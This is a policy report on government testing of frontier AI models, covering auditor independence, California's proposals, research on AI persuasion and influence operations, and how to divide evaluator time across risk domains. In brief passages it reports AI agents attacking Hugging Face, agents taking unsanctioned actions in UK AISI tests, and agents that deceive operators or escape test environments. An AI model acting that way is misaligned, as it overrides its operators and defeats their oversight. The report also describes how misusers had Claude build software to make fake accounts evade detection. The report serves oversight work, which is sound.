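One weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic decided how much of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages, the public could read. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to keep them from government officials who already handle secrets.

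METR worked under a similar restriction when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the company's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them.

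### What California proposes

In November 2026 California published recommendations that would combine earlier testing with outside assessors and add legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered the work in September, after the summer's attacks. Licensed auditors would test models throughout training, development and deployment, Random Lengths News reports. They would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would remove the main weakness of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. The state might also assign auditors to companies, so that an auditor wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill for its next job.

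Other recommendations would give developers 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days now, and extend the rules to more kinds of incident. In the Hugging Face case, if the reporting period had started when OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July, the deadline would have been 22 July instead of 4 August. A shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

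State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. This power might matter if a company refused to act, but it would have done little in July because the attack was over before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

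On automated research, California would be able to limit the use of AI to design AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own work. Disclosure seems easier to put into practice. Almost every AI developer now writes code with an AI assistant, so a limit would need a clear rule for where ordinary help ends and self-improvement begins. A yearly figure for computing power would not require that rule, and officials could compare it with the pace of new models.

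None of this is law yet. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Those are probably the easiest parts to explain to voters, but both apply only after something has gone wrong. Independent testing during training would do more to prevent a repeat of July's events, but it would require many more skilled auditors.

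## Influence operations: the most disputed candidate

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. One person in Bangladesh ran such an operation using a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of invented political stories from Claude. Anthropic found a private note in which the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

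Drafters disagree about this domain more than any other, and so do the companies whose models they would test.

### Persuasion, manipulation and covert campaigns

Persuasion means changing someone's mind, and it can be entirely honest, as when a doctor explains why a patient should stop smoking. Manipulation changes someone's mind by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, usually against their interests. An influence operation may use either. A foreign government that posts accurate stories about a politician's debts under the name of a made-up local newspaper is still running a covert operation.

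Evaluators can measure persuasion fairly well by asking people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model. Manipulation is harder to measure. Evaluators can count false claims, but they also have to agree on what makes an appeal unfair. A test on a model can't measure a whole influence operation, but it can cover some of the work involved, such as building and running a thousand fake accounts.

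The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats persuasion and manipulation as one risk and counts a significant change of opinion as a success for both. By that measure, a model that used good evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory would score as high as one that changed someone's mind by lying. A law with the same definition would penalise developers for making a model good at explaining things.

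### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics by text with one of 19 models. The model argued for one side of an issue drawn from a set of 707, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

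A model's size mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to a model's effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in the later training that shapes how a model responds were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the listener, a common theme in warnings about AI propaganda, added less than half a point.

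Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of saying more, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

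A result about small models matters most for government review. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters shifted people's views by about 6 points alone. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, at least as large as that of the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could build a similar system without access to a frontier model. Reviewers who test only the largest new models would miss such a system, and the American framework of August 2026 excludes open models altogether, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

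### Models against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could beat people who are good at persuasion. They ran four experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

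| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to replies of about that length and made them wait as long as the debaters took, the models only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with how strongly participants felt their partner had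 made things up.

In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to a fundraiser who had worked for a company that once raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. The finding that the model raised more money is solid, but the claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the fundraisers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

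Most of the change in opinion didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The models' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign would therefore probably have the most effect in the last few weeks before a vote.

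It would also need people's attention. Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000, so a campaign has to switch just over 5,000 votes. If one conversation in 50 switched a vote (an invented figure), the campaign would need about 250,000 conversations. A model could easily hold that many, but getting a quarter of the voters to discuss politics with a stranger would be much harder. In the experiments, a typical conversation took 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time.

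### When a model persuades another model

Recruiting thousands of people is slow, so some evaluators have a model try to persuade another model that plays a voter. The latest edition of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models this way. The models shifted the simulated voter's attitude in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts. In a second test, which involved manipulating a vote, they succeeded in 65.3% to 94.4% of attempts.

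These rates are weak evidence of how easily people are persuaded. In the attitude test, any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, and chatbots are trained to be agreeable. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to that training. When they retrained one small model to resist persuasion, its average change of opinion fell by 62%.

The two tests also ranked the models differently. ByteDance's Doubao came last at changing attitudes but first at manipulating votes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on attitudes and came seventh on votes. A government that used one test as a threshold could flag a model that ranks among the safest on the other. The method may be useful for quickly comparing two versions of the same model, but evaluators should check the results with people before anyone acts on them.

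### What real operations have achieved

Developers' misuse reports describe what operators do with the models but mostly record output and reach, because a developer can't see whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic rates many of the operations it finds on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts in turn and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of one party. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Another customer built a commercial platform mainly for use in Malaysia. It ran about a thousand fake accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic placed the platform at the second level because it found no sign that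 the material had spread to real communities.

Staff and contractors who wrote for Russian state media were better placed to reach people because their outlets already had audiences. They used Claude to do the work of extra editors, and some of its text was broadcast. But the one post for which Anthropic gives a view count had only about 2,000 views.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the best evidence about what limits these operations. A network linked to Russia posted AI-written comments through several accounts. Some received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The writing was presumably of similar quality throughout, so OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts.

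Distribution therefore seems to limit these operations more than the quality of the text does. Trust probably matters too, although the evidence is thinner. Operators work hard to seem trustworthy, by inventing local newspapers with named journalists or by repeating a claim across several outlets so that it seems independently confirmed. That effort shows that they expect readers to distrust unfamiliar sources, but the reports don't compare a trusted account with an unknown one of equal size.

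These findings may not hold for long. Most of the operations used models to write posts and articles, while the experiments tested conversations. In the 2025 study, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Operators have begun to try this approach. Anthropic describes a network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group that used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. The reports also cover only operations that companies found among their own customers, and the most successful ones may be better hidden.

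### Opposite decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2023, persuasion seemed an obvious candidate for testing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, named it a priority, and in December OpenAI made it one of four categories in the first version of its safety framework. A model would reach the highest risk level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

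OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025, arguing that the category didn't meet its new criteria and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations.

The EU Code added harmful manipulation that July, and Google DeepMind did so in September. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. The definition sets no minimum size for a "substantial" change.

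The companies disagree less than their lists suggest. Both accept that people will try to use models for manipulation. OpenAI sets rules for its customers and investigates those who break them, while Google DeepMind also wants a warning level for the model itself. Later experiments partly support both positions. A model that beats champion debaters has an ability worth tracking, which favours Google DeepMind's approach. But an effect that shrinks to two points within a year is far below OpenAI's severity threshold, and even further below the ability to persuade almost anyone to do almost anything.

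A government also has reasons to care about influence operations that a company may not share. OpenAI's threshold is based on deaths and financial losses, and a stolen election might cause neither. A government could reasonably count damage to the fairness of its own elections as a severe harm, but it would then need to show that testing models helps prevent that damage.

### The case for testing

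One person can now do work that used to need a staff. The Bangladeshi operation had a single operator, while a Chinese campaign that OpenAI learned of, which targeted critics of the government, involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If models make such campaigns cheap, many more groups will be able to run them, including ones that could never have hired hundreds of people.

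An election also has a fixed date, and most countries have no practical way to repeat one. A false story that spreads two days before the vote may change votes even if every voter learns the truth a week later. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured over ten months would come too late to help much.

Detection can be too slow to help. A former editor of a Russian state outlet in Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, spread invented claims about the country's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December onwards, so it acted at least two months after the vote. Moldovan officials could at least have learned from a pre-release test what kind of help an operator could get from the model.

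### The case against

There is no agreed threshold for how persuasive a model must be before a government delays its release. If a government delayed any model that moved people by more than 10 points in a standard conversation, the rule would catch ordinary chatbots that people use for homework and letters, because the models in the 2026 experiments averaged about 13. It would miss the small open-weight model that researchers had adapted for persuasion, which moved people by about 9 points in the earlier study. The two figures come from different experiments, but any threshold for general persuasiveness would have this problem.

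The harm is also usually gradual, because a propagandist typically has to reach many people many times, whereas a biological attacker needs to succeed only once. Platforms and journalists therefore have time to notice, though the Moldovan case shows that they may not have enough time before an election.

Most of the remedies lie with social media companies, which can remove fake accounts, limit automated posting and check who buys political advertisements. These measures work whichever model wrote the text. A model's developer can refuse to help, but that may change little. When ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user's later reports suggested that the Chinese operators had gone ahead without it. They also ran Chinese models on their own computers.

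Labels on AI-written text are a popular alternative. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would require them on major platforms. Labels would help readers who want to know where a message came from, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Covert operators would also have a strong reason to omit the label.

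### The free-speech objection

The strongest American objection is that the government would be testing models for political persuasion, which is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects. An official who can delay a model for being too persuasive may be tempted to use that power mainly when the model argues for the other party. Even without a formal order, a developer waiting to launch a product worth billions would have good reason to soften the model's answers on immigration or abortion.

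Courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as protected speech. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in National Rifle Association v. Vullo, that officials may not coerce private businesses in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. A review with power over a model's release would give officials the kind of leverage that worried the Court.

The White House has made a similar argument. Its March 2026 framework asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas" (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, reads the free-speech section as aimed mainly at government pressure. The framework would also let Americans seek redress from agencies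 that try to dictate what an AI platform tells people. Reason magazine's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) welcomes this but calls it ironic because, by its account, the same administration had recently tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused.

People in both parties can therefore imagine an administration they wouldn't trust with this test. The American testing centre reports informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes, and this would add to their distrust. The unsigned proposal of November 2026 avoids the problem by excluding content moderation.

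China's rules are an example of what critics fear. According to carvao's newsletter article *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, China has required security assessments since 2023 for generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". Those phrases could describe almost any popular chatbot, and the government that interprets them censors its critics.

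### Testing for covert methods

Supporters of testing reply that evaluators can look for covert methods without judging anyone's opinions. They could invent a country with two political parties and ask a model to run a secret foreign campaign for each. They would record how many convincing fake people the model could create, whether it could keep their accounts from looking automated, whether it would pose as a real newspaper, and how much human help it needed. If the model helped both parties equally, any political bias it had wouldn't affect the score.

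This fits what operators do. The builders of the Malaysian platform had Claude write software that made new accounts behave normally for a while before the operators used them, and that regularly changed the accounts' internet addresses. The builders also took articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets and removed the names of the sources. An evaluator could test for all of that without deciding whether the articles were right.

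The reply is good, but it has gaps. Many of the same skills are useful to honest campaigns, and American law protects anonymous political speech. A model can't reliably tell a foreign agent from a local volunteer, so a test of its abilities can't be limited to foreign use. Even foreign propaganda has some protection, because Americans have a right to receive it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The test is easiest to defend if it focuses on fake identities and impersonation, and if officials can't use its results to delay a release.

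It would also miss the danger that a developer could bias its own chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a developer already has the audience and much of the trust that covert operators lack. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Checking for this requires judging viewpoints, so universities and journalists are better placed to do it than a government.

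### Full review, measurement or monitoring

Under a full review, a high score could lead to a delay or to stronger safeguards, as it might for cyber. A full review would give the government the most influence over developers, and it might be reasonable in a country with an independent regulator and different rules on speech. In the United States, however, officials have no threshold to apply, a delay would affect honest users far more than propagandists, and the courts might well strike the review down.

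A government could instead measure these abilities before release and publish the results, without having the power to block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a broader proposal, under which American testers would have to evaluate every frontier model but couldn't block any. It warns that this requirement would be effective only if the testers had enough staff to keep up, because a developer could release its model once the deadline passed. Having no power to block a release is a serious flaw when the risk is cyber or biological, but it is an advantage for persuasion, because a developer has much less to fear from an official who can't stop its product.

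Measurement would also be fairly cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a thousand 14-minute conversations would cost about £2,800 in participants' time. Questionnaires, a control group and staff would add to that, but the total would still be far less than the cost of a laboratory trial in biology. UK AISI already supports this kind of research and employs several of the people who do it. It doesn't share most of the conversations with outsiders, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model, so other researchers have to rely on the data it does publish.

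Officials could still use a published score to embarrass a company whose politics they disliked. The government could reduce this risk by testing every major model on the same schedule, using equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing positions, and having a university run the experiments.

Monitoring after release is closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic do now. It records what real operators attempt, which no test can do, and companies can pass the details of fake accounts to the platforms that host them. But each company decides what to look for and what to publish, and nobody can monitor a model running on an operator's own computer. A law could require regular reports in a common format and fast warnings to election officials in the months before a vote. The law should limit those reports to fake accounts, impersonation and other covert methods. Otherwise companies might send the government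 lists of customers who were only arguing about politics.

On present evidence, the best choice for the United States is to measure whether models are getting better at running covert influence campaigns, monitor whether anyone is succeeding with such campaigns, and leave influence operations off any list of risks that can delay a release. The case for a full review would be much stronger if a trial outside a paid survey found that AI conversations changed how people voted, or if investigators traced a close election result to an operation that depended on one developer's model.

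## How to divide limited testing capacity among the domains

Vinh Nguyen, who studies AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that developers will release dangerous abilities nobody has evaluated if officials define the scope of a review too narrowly, and that too broad a scope will exhaust the few people who can do the work. Nguyen was writing about the term "covered frontier model" in his half of Ferren and Nguyen's commentary, but the warning applies equally to a list of risk domains. He adds that national security agencies have no established methods for evaluating systems whose abilities change with every update. Experienced testers would therefore be scarce even with more money to hire them.

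A review can cover many domains without testing all of them in depth. Officials could:

1. screen every domain briefly;
2. test a domain in full if its screen comes near the capability threshold;
3. monitor the other domains after release;
4. revise the list on a fixed date and after certain events.

### What a screen looks like

A screen is a quick test of whether a model might be dangerous in one domain. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published a test it had developed with CAISI that could serve as part of a screen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions that someone could ask for good or bad reasons. Scale keeps the questions secret but has run about 30 frontier models on them. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly.

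A score like this doesn't measure how much a novice would gain from the model, so evaluators should use it only to decide whether to test further. They also need to set a cutoff below the threshold for running the full test. Suppose the threshold corresponds to 70% on a screen, and scores on the screen are typically wrong by up to 10 points. Evaluators should then run the full test on any model that scores 60% or more. Some of those tests will be unnecessary, but running them does much less harm than missing a dangerous model.

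Even if a domain's score is low, it should get a full test if the score has risen sharply since the developer's last model, or if the model has a new ability, such as operating a computer, that the screen wasn't designed for. Evaluators should also occasionally run a full test on a domain chosen at random from those the screen cleared. If they find a serious danger, the screen needs replacing.

After release, monitoring would cover the domains that evaluators didn't test in full. Developers would report accounts that seem to be misusing the model in those domains, and a worrying pattern would lead to a full test. Open-weight models need a wider safety margin at the screening stage because this monitoring can't cover them.

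### A 30-day review with 20 evaluators

The figures in this example are invented. A government has 20 evaluators and 30 days with a new model, or 600 evaluator-days. It runs six screens that take 20 evaluator-days each, 120 in total, which is six days' work if everyone does the screens first.

Of the six domains screened, only cyber, biological weapons and autonomy have results near their thresholds, so the remaining 480 evaluator-days go to full tests of those three. The table also shows two ways to free 120 evaluator-days for a full test of influence operations.

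| Domain | Screen | Full test, original plan | With influence, equal cuts | With influence, autonomy dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 20 | 200 | 150 | 190 |
| Biological | 20 | 180 | 135 | 170 |
| Chemical and explosive | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 20 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Influence | 20 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Total evaluator-days | 120 | 480 | 480 | 480 |

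Chemical weapons and explosives share a screen because chemists can judge many of the answers in both. Toxins belong in the biological screen.

The plan's total of 600 evaluator-days is optimistic because it requires every evaluator to work 30 days without a day off. Thirty days usually include about 21 working days, which would give 420 evaluator-days. After the screens, 300 would be left for 480 evaluator-days of work. The government would have to drop the whole biological test or hire nine more people.

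Even a full 30 days may be too short. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, researcher Theo Bearman notes that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and he would like longer access.

### What an influence test would displace

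The influence test needs a quarter of the time available for full tests. An equal cut of a quarter to each of the other three would free that time, but it could reduce a test's value by more than a quarter. If the 100 evaluator-days for autonomy allow 50 runs of an agent, 75 would allow about 37. The chance of missing unsanctioned actions as common as those in UK AISI's July tests would then rise from under 2% to nearly 5%.

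If the government dropped the autonomy test, it could run the cyber and biological tests almost in full, but it would be ignoring a screening result that had just come close to its threshold. It could also keep all four tests by hiring four more evaluators for the month or by extending the review to 36 days, which is longer than Executive Order 14409 allows.

It would be better to run the influence test after release. If its results can't delay a model, there is little reason to spend part of the 30 days before release on it rather than on tests whose results can.

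The arithmetic also leaves out differences in evaluators' skills. Cutting 50 days of cyber testing frees people who can break into networks but may not know how to run an opinion experiment. Over a year, a government can use the formula for net value to help decide whom to hire, but within a single review it has to use the staff it has. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the IAPS collection, recommends a reserve of experts who already have security clearances. He proposes it for emergencies, but the same people could help when an unexpected screen result calls for a specialist.

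### Which models to call in

Evaluators can apply this procedure only to models that reach them. Under Executive Order 14409, only cyber capabilities trigger review, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not reach them. Adding biology tests would not catch such a model unless the trigger were also widened.

A better rule would call in a model if it meets either of two conditions:

- its general capability is close to that of the best models already reviewed;
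- its score in any one domain passes a limit for that domain.

The general measure would catch most frontier models, because their abilities tend to rise together across domains, and the single-domain limits would catch specialised models. Officials could check both before the review starts by running automated questions through an API, which should take hours or days.

Nguyen would similarly consider whether a system is among the best in areas that matter to national security, including autonomous operations, cyber operations and scientific reasoning. He would judge the whole system, because a model that looks unremarkable alone could become a potent cyber weapon when connected to other software. His other condition, that the system present "novel or unresolved assurance challenges", is too vague for a developer to apply to its own model. Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, suggests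 adding two clearer criteria, CBRN capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien wants the trigger to cover models that a company never plans to release, which would require a review before internal use.

Another option is to decide what to test based on the company rather than the model. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, bases its audits and assessments on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Revenue is easy to check and hard to manipulate through the choice of benchmark. But a small company could train a dangerous biological model, and a large one releases many updates that hardly need review. Company size is therefore a poor basis for deciding which models need testing, though it is a sensible one for duties such as keeping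 records.

A wide trigger also takes up testing time, because every model it admits needs six screens. If each of the 20 evaluators works 220 days a year, they have 4,400 evaluator-days. Screening 12 models would use 1,440 of them and leave enough for six full reviews at 480 evaluator-days each. Screening 24 would leave enough for three. With 36, the evaluators would spend almost the whole year on screens and couldn't complete any full reviews, which is the exhaustion that Nguyen warns about. The trigger should therefore cover a wide range of subjects but admit a model only if it is exceptional in at least one of them.

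Officials should also publish an outline of the trigger, so that developers can tell whether it has changed since their last release and plan accordingly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

### Matching domains to agencies

In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested that tests on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might have the right skills to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division of the work is a good starting point because it accounts for both who has the knowledge and how much of it is secret.

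| Domain | Who could lead | How much is secret | Who could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA | Much of it | CAISI and civilian cyber defenders |
| Biological | CAISI, with federal biodefence experts | Some | Energy Department laboratories |
| Chemical and explosive | CAISI, with Defense and Homeland Security | Some | Police bomb technicians |
| Radiological and nuclear | NNSA | Almost all | Energy Department laboratories |
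| Autonomy | CAISI | Little, apart from company secrets | Outside evaluators such as METR |
| Influence | A university | Little | CAISI |

The government already employs many of these people. At a Senate hearing in July, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University listed biologists, nuclear weapons experts and national laboratory staff, and urged the government to use all of them, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The agencies have also begun to work together. NIST signed an AI agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but the agreement covers a wider research programme, not the testing of frontier models.

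The current arrangement for cyber is partly due to chance. Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury a leading role in developing the benchmark, together with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Matthew Ferren suspects that the Treasury was given this role because it is one of the few departments that still have the staff.

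A single department could cover every domain instead. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. The department has nuclear experts and secure buildings, but it would need to borrow people who know how criminals attack hospitals. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects mainly because, by its account, the department could nationalise a model if it judged certain disasters likely enough. A developer facing that threat would have a strong reason to share as little as possible.

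When several agencies are involved, one has to coordinate. Otherwise a developer might receive six requests for access, each with its own deadline. CAISI is the natural choice because it already has agreements with the main developers, though it would need a permanent director and a much larger budget.

### An agency that sets and applies its own threshold

The Federation of American Scientists objects to how much power the order gives the NSA. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the standard contains a technical mistake, nobody outside the process could notice it.

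Liu slightly overstates the director's control, since the Treasury and CISA share the work on the standard and other officials must be consulted. But all of them are inside the government and the standard is classified, so the main point of the objection still holds.

She proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit bodies that work mostly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and restrictions on outside work mean they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

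Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have government contracts. In the 30-day example, holding up everyone for five days while an assessor checked the NSA's work would use 100 evaluator-days, as many as the whole autonomy test. It would take fewer evaluator-days to have the centres check the benchmark and threshold between reviews, and look at individual models only when a result is close to the threshold or a developer disputes it.

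The centres would be independent of developers but not of the departments that fund them. Adding a few outside evaluators with no defence contracts would help offset that dependence, at least in the less secret domains. Bearman also wants qualified outsiders to share the testing, because government staff may not keep up with the number of new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes letting private assessors take over more gradually, as a market for them develops and only with government approval. The government would keep the authority to act if they failed.

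### Cato's objections and the case for breadth

Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that government vetting of AI models does more harm than officials expect. He says it invites political favouritism, leaves companies unsure of the law and lets the industry capture its regulator. His main example is the export controls on Fable, which the government imposed without a public standard for what made the model too dangerous. He wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks, with checks on the officials who enforce them.

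Another worry is the burden on developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that developers often produce a new model within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The Cato Institute fears that voluntary standards could become mandatory in practice if government buyers, courts or business partners start to expect them. Cato would limit any duty to suppress content to a short, written list of catastrophic harms.

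The argument for testing many domains is that the government can't prepare for a danger it never looks for. Bearman makes this argument about weapons and automated AI research. Others would extend review much further. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes in a September paper, described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), that most industry proposals target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. The paper also warns about regulatory capture and rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals, a concern Londoño shares.

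Testing more domains raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a review with six independent tests has about a 26% chance of at least one. This is a strong argument against a long list of domains if any alarm can stop a release, but a much weaker one if an alarm from a screening test leads only to a fuller test. In that case, a false alarm takes up some evaluator-days for the government, and the developer only has to answer a few extra questions.

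Screening also partly answers Londoño's objection to rules based on broad concerns about a model's capacity or computing power instead of specific risks. A general capability trigger resembles such a rule, but here it would only bring a model in for screening. Officials could ask for changes or a delay only after a full test found that the model had passed a threshold for a named risk.

Much of what Cato objects to comes from officials' discretion, which doesn't depend on how many domains the list covers. The current American framework covers only one, yet the Cato Institute's news release *Cato's Londoño* (2026) quotes Londoño complaining that hardly anyone outside knows what the government is evaluating. A published list of six domains with a firm deadline would be more predictable than a secret list of one. It would also cost more, and Londoño is right that a deadline means little if the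 government can use another power to hold a model back. Congress could address that by requiring public reasons and a right of appeal whenever officials delay a model, whatever power they use.

### How a list goes wrong

Officials often choose what to test for based on the most recent event. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the order that followed covered only cyber risks. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, and Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler cited the attack when they announced a bill on rogue agents, WLRN reports. Londoño argues in the Washington Examiner that an administration that answers every advance with panic and heavier regulation hardly has a policy.

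An incident is still evidence and should be considered. But a list of domains is suspect if every entry matches a headline and nobody can say how the newest one did on severity, uplift or the other tests for inclusion.

Adding domains to the list can also make the testing of each one shallower. Dividing the 480 evaluator-days equally among six domains would give each of them 80, less than half of what the biological test needs, so the review would find less even though it looked more thorough. The same problem appears in reports with many headings and one benchmark score under each, and in thresholds that nobody has defined. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risks.

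Combined risks are harder to spot because each part may look harmless. Suppose a model is fairly good at both inventing convincing fake companies and chemistry, but below the threshold in each. The influence and chemistry teams would each report a clear screen, but the two abilities together might help someone buy a restricted ingredient. Two warning signs are an incident that no team thinks is its responsibility and a full test in which a model succeeds by using a skill from another domain. Evaluators could take 10 days from each of the three full tests and use those 30 days for a joint exercise built around a realistic plot.

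Never removing a domain from the list is the opposite mistake from forgetting a danger. Officials may keep an unnecessary test because they could be blamed for the next attack if they drop a domain, but are unlikely to be blamed for testing too much. In a year with 12 reviews, an unnecessary screen uses 240 evaluator-days, half the time needed for full tests in one review. A sign of this mistake is that a domain has gone years without a result near its threshold and nobody has asked why. Low scores alone don't justify removing a domain, because the next model may do better. Repeated trials that find no uplift are a better reason, but monitoring should continue after the screen stops.

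### Revising the list

The fixed date should probably come about twice a year, since models' abilities in some domains now double in less than six months. A domain should lapse after two years unless officials renew it in writing, which would force them to justify keeping domains they would rather not think about.

Some events should prompt a revision sooner:

- a screen becomes so easy that it no longer separates the strongest models from the rest;
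- an open-weight model passes a threshold;
- a careful trial finds large uplift, or none, where officials expected the opposite;
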